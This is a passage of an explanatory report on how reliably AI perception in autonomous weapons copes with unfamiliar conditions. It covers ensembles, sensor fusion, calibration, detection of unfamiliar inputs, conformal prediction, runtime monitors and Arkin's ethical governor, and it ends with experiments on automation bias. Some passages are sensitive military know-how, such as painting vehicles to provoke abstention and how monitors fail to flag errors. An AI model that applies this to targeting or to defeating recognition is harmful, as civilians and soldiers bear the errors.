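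The method works with any classifier, but an ordinary one does badly on noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes two remedies: training the classifier on noise, or putting a model that removes noise in front of it. The second lets engineers use a strong existing classifier, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which had 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. That study found that combining several votes raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Classifying many noisy copies of every video frame is a heavy load for the computer on a cheap drone. The method also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so it may guarantee a wrong answer, such as classifying an ambulance as a military truck.

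### Why redundant models fail together

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, typically by a vote. If three models are each wrong on 10% of images and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 10%, so the benefit depends on how much the models' errors actually differ. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recommended building AI for high-risk uses, including weapons, from ensembles of diverse models, so that no single model's flaw would be decisive.

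In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured the correlation between the results of 17 vision-language models from eight families. Models in the same family share their design, data and training methods. On the main set of questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters, and their weighted vote was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

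Language models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Shared training data is a likely cause of correlated errors between models. Suppose two models of different design learn from the same photographs. If every pickup truck with a mounted gun is labeled hostile, both learn that rule. If the military vehicles mostly stand on mud, both may learn to look for mud. If no photograph shows the ambulances of a particular region, neither model can learn what they look like. Bugaud's results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't separate the effect of shared data from that of shared design. Some of the correlation also arises because some questions are hard for every model.

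Diversity among combined models helps when engineers can achieve it. Corso and colleagues cite an experiment that combined two very different models, with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, and gained about 7%. The most promising way to achieve this diversity is probably to train the models with different data and goals rather than repeat the same training run.

An ensemble can also be useful without a majority vote. If a weapon may attack only when every model agrees, the ensemble can't produce more false positives than the model that produces the fewest, however correlated the errors are. It will miss more real targets, though, and people may trust unanimity too much, as the Patriot crews apparently did in 2003.

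### Several sensors

Two sensors of different types can be more independent than two models that share a camera, because different physical conditions disable each sensor. Darkness disables an ordinary camera but not a radar, and paint that disrupts recognition from camera images does not affect the radar echo.

The best current measurements come from driverless cars. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) simulated dirty lenses and lost returns from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. With the lenses partly covered, the score of a detector that used only cameras fell from 35.6 to 20.9, while that of a detector that combined cameras and LiDAR fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. The combined detector's score fell to 50.1 when the LiDAR was degraded instead. It depended mainly on LiDAR, and the cameras were a weak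 substitute.

Adding a sensor can even make detection worse. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) tested a detector that used LiDAR and radar, which scored 38.8 in weather that completely covered the camera. When they added the camera and retrained everything, the score fell to 25.4 because the useless images interfered with the good data. They then trained a component to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and suppress the unreliable parts, which raised the score to 38.4. In scenes where the weather only partly covered the camera, this version did better than the detector without a camera.

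That component worked because the researchers had sorted the recordings by how badly weather obscured the camera. When they trained a similar component without those labels, it lowered the overall scores. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that many methods for robust sensor fusion focus on predefined corruptions and the failure of a whole sensor. A decoy that resembles a tank to both sensors fits neither category, because both sensors work correctly and their readings match.

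### What large pretrained models changed

Most of these methods date from when engineers trained a vision model on one fairly small collection of images. Today engineers usually adapt a large model that has already learned from a huge number of images. In 2023, Corso and colleagues compared over 500 models and found that more data, ensembles and large pretrained models each improved an overall reliability score.

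Hesse and colleagues measured the effect of two kinds of pretraining. In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns from images without labels, and engineers then fine-tune it on labelled ones. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. The researchers compared each kind of pretrained model with its own group of ordinary models.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept in new styles | Share kept under attack |
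|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 84% | 73% | 24% |
| Ordinary models | 81% | 56% | 18% |
| Vision-language models | 74% | 100% | 10% |

Pretraining helped a great deal with new styles, without reducing ordinary accuracy in the self-supervised models. The vision-language models did as well on sketches and other unusual pictures as on ordinary photographs. Their ordinary accuracy was lower, partly because they had not been trained on the test's categories. Pretraining helped much less against attacks. In *Robustness Tokens*, size and broad training alone gave a large version of the pretrained model DINOv2 almost no protection. It classified only 1.8% of images correctly under attack, and 60.1% after the researchers hardened it.

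Results are also less favourable for images taken from above, which matter more to weapons than sketches do. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested models on satellite and similar images from new places, sensors and periods, and found that no model was the most robust to every kind of shift. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a separate study that summarises these results, all the models lost roughly 15 to 20%, and pretraining on images of the Earth gave no advantage over pretraining on everyday photographs. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) found that pretraining tended to help when labelled data was scarce, but models still generalised poorly to new regions.

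### Changes nobody specified

Each of these methods protects against a specified set of changes. Augmentation uses a list of alterations, DRO uses a set of distributions, and adversarial training and smoothing use a limit on the size of a change. Fusion methods learn from the sensor faults in their training data. Training does not penalise a model for failing outside the set. In the earlier example, model B has the lowest worst-case loss across clear weather and fog, but its loss in snow could be 0.30 or 0.95, either of which would be equally consistent with its training. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) points out that models that are almost indistinguishable on familiar data can behave very differently under distribution shift.

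*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a way of predicting an image classifier's errors by checking whether its answers changed when the image did. On noisy images, the method improved error detection by 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it had learned from examples of the same noise. If it had instead learned from every other type of corruption, the gain was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

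Vision-language models recognise sketches well, although hardly anyone prepared them for a particular style of sketch. This is weaker evidence than it seems that broad training can work for variations outside the specified set, because the web images used to train these models include many sketches and many blurred and noisy photographs. Models that did well on older tests of "unseen" changes may simply have seen those changes in training.

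In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out that explanation. They invented six distortions that hardly occur even in huge web collections, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models and showed distorted images to 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. This is strong evidence that broad training can make models robust to changes that nobody specified.

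Training one model on the exact distortions still raised its accuracy, from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical strips. The comparison with people also used whichever model did best on each distortion, whereas a military has to choose one model before it knows which distortion it will face.

A trained model can handle some unfamiliar inputs, but training alone gives no assurance about which ones, so the argument holds only in this weaker form. Newer models will probably handle more of them than those in the 2025 test. But the distortions in that test left the right answer unchanged, since a dog covered in stickers is still a dog. When a soldier puts down a rifle or fighters seize an ambulance, the right decision changes, although the object may look the same. A model trained to give the same answer despite every distortion has learned nothing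 about when the answer should change.

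## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and holding fire

Engineers can add software that detects when a model is likely to be wrong and withholds a decision. This is called abstention, and for a weapon it usually means holding fire or referring the case to a person. Abstention works only if some signal predicts the model's errors and holding fire does less harm than guessing.

### Accurate but badly calibrated

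The obvious signal is the model's own confidence score. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Formally, for every confidence level *p*,

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

An accurate model can still be badly calibrated. Suppose model A labels 1,000 vehicles, each with a confidence of 0.99, and gets 900 right. Model B gives every label a confidence of 0.70 and gets 700 right, so it is perfectly calibrated despite being less accurate. A commander who trusted model A's scores would expect 10 errors and get 100.

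*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the total. The result is 0.09 for model A and 0 for model B.

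Real models show the same split. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, a fairly recent image model, was right on 86.2% of ordinary photographs with a calibration error of 0.094. An older model was right on only 81.8%, but its calibration error was lower, at 0.038. ConvNeXt's confidence scores were too low, which is the safer direction for a weapon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident in a question-answering test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Across the 123 answers it gave with a stated confidence of at least 90%, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct.

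Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number using a labelled sample. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 without changing any of its answers.

For abstention to work, a model's scores must be well calibrated and also lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Model B is well calibrated, but it gives every vehicle the same score, so no threshold can separate its 700 right answers from its 300 wrong ones.

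### Noisy data and lack of experience

A truck seen through haze from four kilometres away may cover a dozen pixels that fit a military truck and a civilian one equally well. More training would not reduce this uncertainty, which researchers call aleatoric, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. Flying closer would help.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training examples. For instance, a sharp image may show a type of rocket launcher that was missing from the training data. Training on pictures of that launcher would help, but flying closer would not.

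A confidence score mostly reflects how clearly the image favours one known label over the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that happens to have a feature separating cats from dogs. A weapon's model could likewise give the strange launcher a high score and the hazy truck a low one, even though the model was trained on thousands of trucks.

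*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes between inputs that have merely changed and inputs that contain less information about the answer, because tests that only repaint or restyle images do not cover both kinds of uncertainty.

### What a confidence threshold achieves

The simplest way for a model to abstain is to decide only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, a model labels 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian in familiar conditions and another 1,000 in conditions missing from its training data.

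| Threshold | Familiar: share decided | Familiar: errors among those decided | Unfamiliar: share decided | Unfamiliar: errors among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (decide everything) | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 38% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 4.7% | 80% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 2.4% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.5% | 30% | 33% |

In familiar conditions, the strictest threshold removes nearly all the errors but leaves 60% of vehicles undecided. In unfamiliar conditions, it leaves 70% undecided, and a third of the remaining answers are still wrong, because the model's confidence scores are about as high when it is wrong as when it is right. Where military vehicles are rare, the share of attacks that are wrong could be far higher than the table's figures.

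*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of models for satellite and aerial images, found this pattern when it tested 16 models on pictures with simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and nearly all the models became overconfident. Letting the models decline the 10% of cases they were least confident about improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit shrank to about zero as the cloud thickened. The Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program seems to have had the same problem.

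Temperature scaling did not help, because engineers had chosen the temperature using clear images. Under moderate cloud, the models pretrained on images of the Earth had an average calibration error of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. A different final layer, based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Only a small final part of these models was trained for the task, so fuller training might give better results.

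Hekler and colleagues found that newer models' calibration error on everyday photographs fell as the images got worse, but this was because the models started out underconfident and their accuracy dropped towards their confidence. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images left one of the models worse calibrated under severe distortion than it was without the correction.

### Separate detectors

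Engineers can also add a dedicated detector to flag unfamiliar inputs. A common type uses features, the numbers a network computes just before it assigns a label. The detector stores the features of many familiar images, measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a limit. Engineers might set the limit so that the detector flags 1% of familiar images.

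Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested such a detector for the US Navy and Air Force. They trained networks to recognise ten types of military vehicle in simulated radar images with added noise, then tried other images. One network gave these results:

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correct among flagged | Correct among the rest |
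|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | 66% | 98% | 99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 88% | 25% | 36% |

On the real images from similar angles, holding fire on the flagged ones would have lowered the error rate from 31% to 24%, a useful but modest improvement. On the noise-free simulated images, the weapon would have held fire on two thirds of the vehicles, although the network recognised nearly all of them. From the steeper angle, the detector rightly flagged most images, but the network was wrong on 9 of the 14 that the detector let through. Another network got 81% of the steep images right, but the detector flagged 96% of them. Rainey and colleagues concluded that an image's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether the network will be wrong.

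Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network was not trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. A network trained only to tell tanks from trucks may similarly lack features that separate an ambulance from a truck. The features that best exposed one kind of unfamiliar image also did worse on other kinds, so engineers can't pick the right ones without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear. The networks tested were small, but Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not remove the underlying problem.

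Training a network on images from a given angle for only some vehicle types can make it worse at recognising other types from that angle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a network trained on radar images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and of 10 other types from only one of them. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, it recognised the 10 types from the missing angle only 9% of the time. It assigned 89.5% of those images to one of the 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the angle with them. Accuracy was higher, at 22%, when no type had training images from that angle. The paper describes the mistakes as confident but gives no confidence scores.

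It also suggests a remedy that does not depend on the network. The aircraft's viewing angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the angles on file for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check would catch many of these errors, but it only covers conditions that someone thought to record.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Engineers first run the model on *n* labelled images that it did not train on. For each image they calculate a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true label, so a high score means a bad miss. To be right with probability 1 − *α*, they sort the scores and take the one at position

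*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than that value. With 999 images and *α* = 0.05, *k* is 950. If the 950th score is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives "military truck" 0.55, "civilian truck" 0.40 and "bus" 0.05, the set contains both truck labels, and a weapon designed to be cautious holds fire.

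If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 950 with probability 95%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets.

The 95% guarantee holds only if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that it could have swapped places with any of them without changing the probabilities. An unanticipated situation breaks this condition. If the weapon meets a kind of vehicle for which it has no label, no set can contain the right answer, so coverage for those vehicles is 0%. If they make up a fifth of the traffic, and the sets are right for 95% of the rest, overall coverage falls to 76%. The output doesn't reveal the change, and the set for an unfamiliar vehicle may contain only "military truck". Engineers could restore the guarantee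 with labelled images from the new situation, but nobody has those before it arises.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images, so the error rate among those the weapon attacks can be higher. Out of 1,000 vehicles, 50 may get sets that omit the true label. If the weapon attacks only the 100 vehicles whose sets contain "military truck" alone, and 40 of the misses are among them, 40% of the attacks are wrong.

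Other versions limit errors among the answers that the system acts on, but they can be very cautious. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models' claims that an object is present in a picture. To keep false claims below 5%, the system had to abstain on over 80% of cases. The researchers reduced abstentions by letting the system zoom in for a second look. Adding this step to an already calibrated filter invalidated the error guarantee, so they had to recalibrate the whole procedure with the second look included. A drone that flies closer when its identification of an object is uncertain would also need to be calibrated with that step included.

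### When detection is possible in principle

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends work first published in 2022 on when detection is learnable. Roughly, it is learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, whichever of the allowed kinds of unfamiliar data appears.

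They proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. If the same picture could show an ordinary army truck or one that fighters have handed over to medics, no rule based on the picture can be right in both cases. They proved that it is also impossible under some conditions without overlap. But detection can be learned when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

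*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved a conjecture from the earlier work by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the number of examples. Any finite collection of familiar images leaves gaps, and without further assumptions the unfamiliar images could lie in any of them. Detection becomes learnable if some minimum distance separates the two kinds, or if they don't overlap and the probability density of one kind varies smoothly enough.

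These theorems rule out guarantees, but detectors can still be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data have helpful properties such as a clear gap. Weapon designers can't assume that inputs will have these properties. A bird is unlike a tank by almost any measure, but a decoy is built to resemble one, and a van converted into an ambulance may differ from an ordinary van by one painted symbol.

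### How well large models flag their own errors

Large language models used to be poor at declining to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable, outdated or missing information. Training a model to reason step by step worsened abstention by 24% on average. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) scores factual questions at +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale that runs to 100.

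By December 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which used a harder set of questions, was 67. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved it by answering 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time, compared with 4% for a version of Google's Gemini 4. The scoring partly explains why the top model guesses, since answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A weapon that may hit civilians needs a much higher threshold for firing.

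Calibration on images has improved too. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that models from June 2026 were overconfident by up to 29 percentage points, while the best ones from July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The same model was overconfident by about 16 points on the question-answering test, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

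A model's accuracy also doesn't predict its calibration. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated, and Corso and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs were largely independent. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. In a small test of 48 hard science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always repeated its answer, but its most common answer was right for only 58% of the questions.

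Some errors come with high confidence scores, so a confidence threshold can't catch them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three openly available vision-language models misread a picture with confidence above 0.99, for instance by denying that a visible object was there. Their answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

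### Is holding fire safe?

Designers who make a weapon hold fire when it is unsure assume that doing nothing is the safe choice. For a loitering munition searching for vehicles, that is nearly true. If the software cannot identify a vehicle, the munition can keep circling and look again from another side. The target may escape and kill someone later, and the munition has to come down somewhere when its fuel runs out, but waiting carries little risk and usually gives the software better information.

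Holding fire may be the most dangerous choice for a ship about to be hit. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers five kilometres in 17 seconds. If the defensive gun holds fire because the radar echo looks unfamiliar, the missile arrives before anyone can identify it. The firing threshold, which weighs the harm from each kind of error, should be lower for the gun than for the munition, because failing to stop a missile may kill much of the crew. The gun's software therefore needs a different default, and perhaps an intermediate response such as launching decoys.

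Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down, but the Patriot battery that failed to fire at Dhahran left its own side's soldiers unprotected.

An opponent can also provoke abstention on purpose. Making a tank look unlike anything in the training data, so that the weapon holds fire, is easier than making it look like a particular civilian object. Public tests of this tactic against military systems seem scarce, but the detector tested by Rainey and colleagues flagged two thirds of the simulated images merely because they lacked the noise used in training. Covering a tank with a tarpaulin and painting it in unusual colours might have a similar effect.

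An army whose weapons keep holding fire on unfamiliar objects could respond by treating unfamiliarity as a sign of hostility. That would be worse for civilians than having no detector, because a family's car piled high with furniture also looks unfamiliar. Accepting the missed targets protects civilians better, but it lets enemy forces prevent an attack by painting their vehicles to look unfamiliar.

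Troops who rely on the weapon bear much of the risk when it holds fire. If all the drones protecting a platoon run the same software, fog can make them all hold fire at the same time. Soldiers can plan for this if they can predict it, for example by keeping artillery ready on foggy days. If they can't, they have a strong reason to lower the threshold or turn the detector off, especially in bad conditions, when the model's errors are most common.

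## Fixed rules, limits on use and human supervision

Some safeguards work outside the learned model. Programmers can write fixed rules that override it, commanders can restrict where and for how long the weapon operates, and a person can watch the weapon and intervene. These safeguards are easier to inspect than a trained network, but most still depend on correct information about what is in front of the weapon.

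### A simple monitor beside a complex model

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a simple, separately checked monitor and a safe fallback. The complex controller, typically a learned model, runs the system in normal conditions. If the monitor detects that the system is about to exceed its safe limits, it switches control to the fallback, a program that performs less well but is more dependable. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), designers commonly choose this arrangement when a learned model could behave unacceptably at a critical moment.

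The monitor has to act before the system becomes unsafe. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and *R* the smaller set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside *S*. The monitor allows the complex controller's next command only if the predicted next state is in *R*.

Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross. Banking at 45 degrees, it needs about 92 metres to turn parallel to the boundary. It covers another 30 metres if the fallback takes a second to respond, and its estimated position may be wrong by 50 metres. The monitor therefore has to take over about 172 metres before the boundary. At 60 metres per second, this distance increases to about 477 metres.

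This monitor can apply the same rule whether the drone is heading for the boundary because of a bug, a strange image or a situation nobody thought of, since all of them produce the same dangerous position and speed. In practice the limits also depend on wind, altitude and damage to the aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes working out such a boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

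Target recognition is much harder to monitor, because no simple instrument measures whether a truck is an ambulance, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs. The Department of Defense suggests checking whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the training range, and whether a tiny change to the input would alter the output. When researchers tested detectors of this kind on unfamiliar radar images, the detectors failed to flag many wrong answers.

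Let *e* be the share of decisions the learned model gets wrong, *m* the share of those errors that the monitor misses, and *b* the share of the remaining cases in which the fallback fails too. The share of decisions in which an error gets through is

*e* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*].

If the model errs in 2% of cases, the monitor misses 10% of those errors and the fallback fails 5% of the time, the system as a whole fails in 0.29% of cases. In unfamiliar terrain, the model might err in 20% of cases and the monitor might miss 70% of the errors. With the same fallback, the system would then fail in 14.3% of cases, about 50 times as often.

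Testers therefore have to examine the monitor and the fallback in the conditions in which the model fails. The Department of Defense wants them to verify that the monitor can detect in real time whether the model is dependable, that control passes to the fallback quickly enough, and that the parts do not interact in harmful ways. If the fallback is a person, testers must also look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. The extra parts can make it harder to find out why a system failed.

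The fallback also has to be safe. The autonomy guidebook presents runtime assurance mainly as a way to test systems safely, and on a test range a drone in trouble can usually land. A weapon's fallback can be to hold fire, but that isn't safe when it is defending a ship from a missile seconds away.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a similar check on the decision to attack. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a technical report from 2007, he described an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. Programmers give it constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, some of which forbid an attack while others require one. It permits an attack only if

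no prohibition is violated **and** at least one obligation applies.

The governor blocks an attack unless some rule calls for it, even if no rule protects the target, so the weapon holds fire by default. If the target passes this check, the software compares the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions to find a combination that would be effective without excessive harm to civilians. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

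*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) demonstrated a prototype governor in simulation. In one scenario, modelled on an event in Afghanistan, a drone found a gathering of enemy fighters in a cemetery. The fighters were a legitimate target, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was a protected site.

The simulation gave the governor the fact that the site was a cemetery. A real governor would have to get that fact from a map or a classifier, and critics such as Noel Sharkey object that no sensor can reliably tell civilians from fighters. Like any other engagement rule, the governor depends on the same perception system whose errors it is meant to catch, so it could not prevent an attack on a misidentified ambulance.

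Arkin accepted that perception was an unsolved research problem, so he made sufficient certainty about the target's identity a condition of any attack. He also argued that a robot with no need to protect itself can wait or move closer until it is sure, and that robots should be judged against the conduct of human soldiers, who also misperceive things.

The first part of this answer works only if the software is less certain when it is wrong, and in unfamiliar conditions it often isn't. The comparison with soldiers is fair, but it only gives a standard for judging the weapon and doesn't improve the weapon's perception. The governor is still useful against a narrower failure, in which the software recognises everything correctly but proposes an unlawful attack.

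Numerical constraints can also have odd effects. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose that commanders set ethical measures before a simulation, software weighs those measures, and commanders then choose among the best options. They assume that someone has already found acceptable measures. Their method gives less weight to a measure that varies little, so casualties would count for less if they were similarly high in every scenario. This makes some sense for ranking options, because a harm common to all of them doesn't help distinguish between them. But it would be dangerous to use the method to decide whether to attack at all, because that decision needs an absolute limit like the governor's.

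### Limits on where, when and what

Commanders can also keep a weapon out of situations it might handle badly. Suppose a loitering munition is searching for a mobile missile launcher, and its software mistakes one in every 500 civilian trucks for a launcher. If it searches 300 square kilometres with five civilian trucks per square kilometre, it will scan 1,500 trucks and wrongly flag three on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 95%. If intelligence narrows the search to 10 square kilometres of farmland with one civilian truck for every two square kilometres, the munition will scan only five, and the chance falls to 1%.

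The commander has removed 1,495 opportunities for the software to be wrong, without making it any better at recognising trucks. This also prevents errors from situations nobody anticipated in the other 290 square kilometres.

Each type of limit removes different risks and can fail in its own way:

| Limit | What it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Towns, hospitals and roads outside the boundary | Jamming makes the weapon misjudge its position |
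| Duration | Changes that happen long after launch | The scene changes within minutes |
| Target type | Attacks on people or on objects with civilian uses | The software misidentifies the object |
| Number of attacks | Repeated mistakes by one weapon | An army launches many weapons at once |
| Self-deactivation | Weapons that stay dangerous after the mission | The mechanism does not work |

The rules on landmines offer a precedent for the last row. An amended protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates them if self-destruction fails, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. These requirements limit the danger to people whom a mine cannot distinguish from soldiers, such as a farmer returning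 to a field.

Tight limits reduce military effectiveness. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour from the centre of a circular 10-square-kilometre area would leave it in under three minutes, so the army would need fresh intelligence and a munition already nearby. It would also have to give up attacking launchers whose position it doesn't know, the targets for which a searching weapon is most useful.

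That drawback gives commanders a reason to widen the area or extend the search. Missions can also exceed the operating envelope without anyone deciding that they should, for example when refugees start using the farm road. Engineers designed the Patriot to move often and run for a few hours at a time against Soviet aircraft in Europe. In the Gulf in 1991, the Army used it against ballistic missiles, and the battery at Dhahran ran for about 100 hours, long enough for its clock error to become fatal. According to the General Accounting Office's report on the failure, the Army had warned Patriot users four days earlier about "very long run times" but had not told them how long was too long.

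A limit is therefore more dependable if it is numerical and the weapon enforces it. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the American directive on autonomous weapons requires reviewers to verify, before formal development, that a system will finish its engagements in a time consistent with the commander's intent, obtain further orders or terminate the engagement. If jamming has cut the radio link, the weapon cannot obtain further orders, so it must be able to stop by itself when its time runs out.

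### What a human supervisor needs

A person may stop an error that rules and limits do not. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may be able to abort an attack but does not approve each one. With other weapons and with targeting software, a person approves each recommendation. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, the power to override a machine, from indirect control, the trust people can have in its performance because of how others designed and tested it.

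In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the US delegation to the UN expert group said that an operator with direct control would still exercise little, if any, judgement if they were "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes.

To stop an error, the supervisor has to notice it, have time to act, have information that does not come from the same faulty source, and be willing to overrule the machine. If each condition holds in 80% of the cases where the previous ones do, the supervisor will stop only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the errors.

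Even a conscientious reviewer can become less willing to veto software's recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A careful reviewer who vetoes 90% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones will make 9 justified vetoes and 99 unjustified ones. Commanders who see that 92% of the vetoes are mistaken may press for fewer of them, and the reviewer may start to agree. More accurate software adds to this problem, because when fewer recommendations are wrong, a larger share of vetoes will be mistaken.

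### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can make people miss a problem that the machine fails to report or follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

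Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. Some were told the advice came from a human analyst, and others that it came from an AI. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much participants knew about AI.

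People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new weapon could therefore produce the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. But the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, so the study is better evidence about how knowledge changes trust than about how often soldiers would make mistakes.

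Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark. They had to identify it and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

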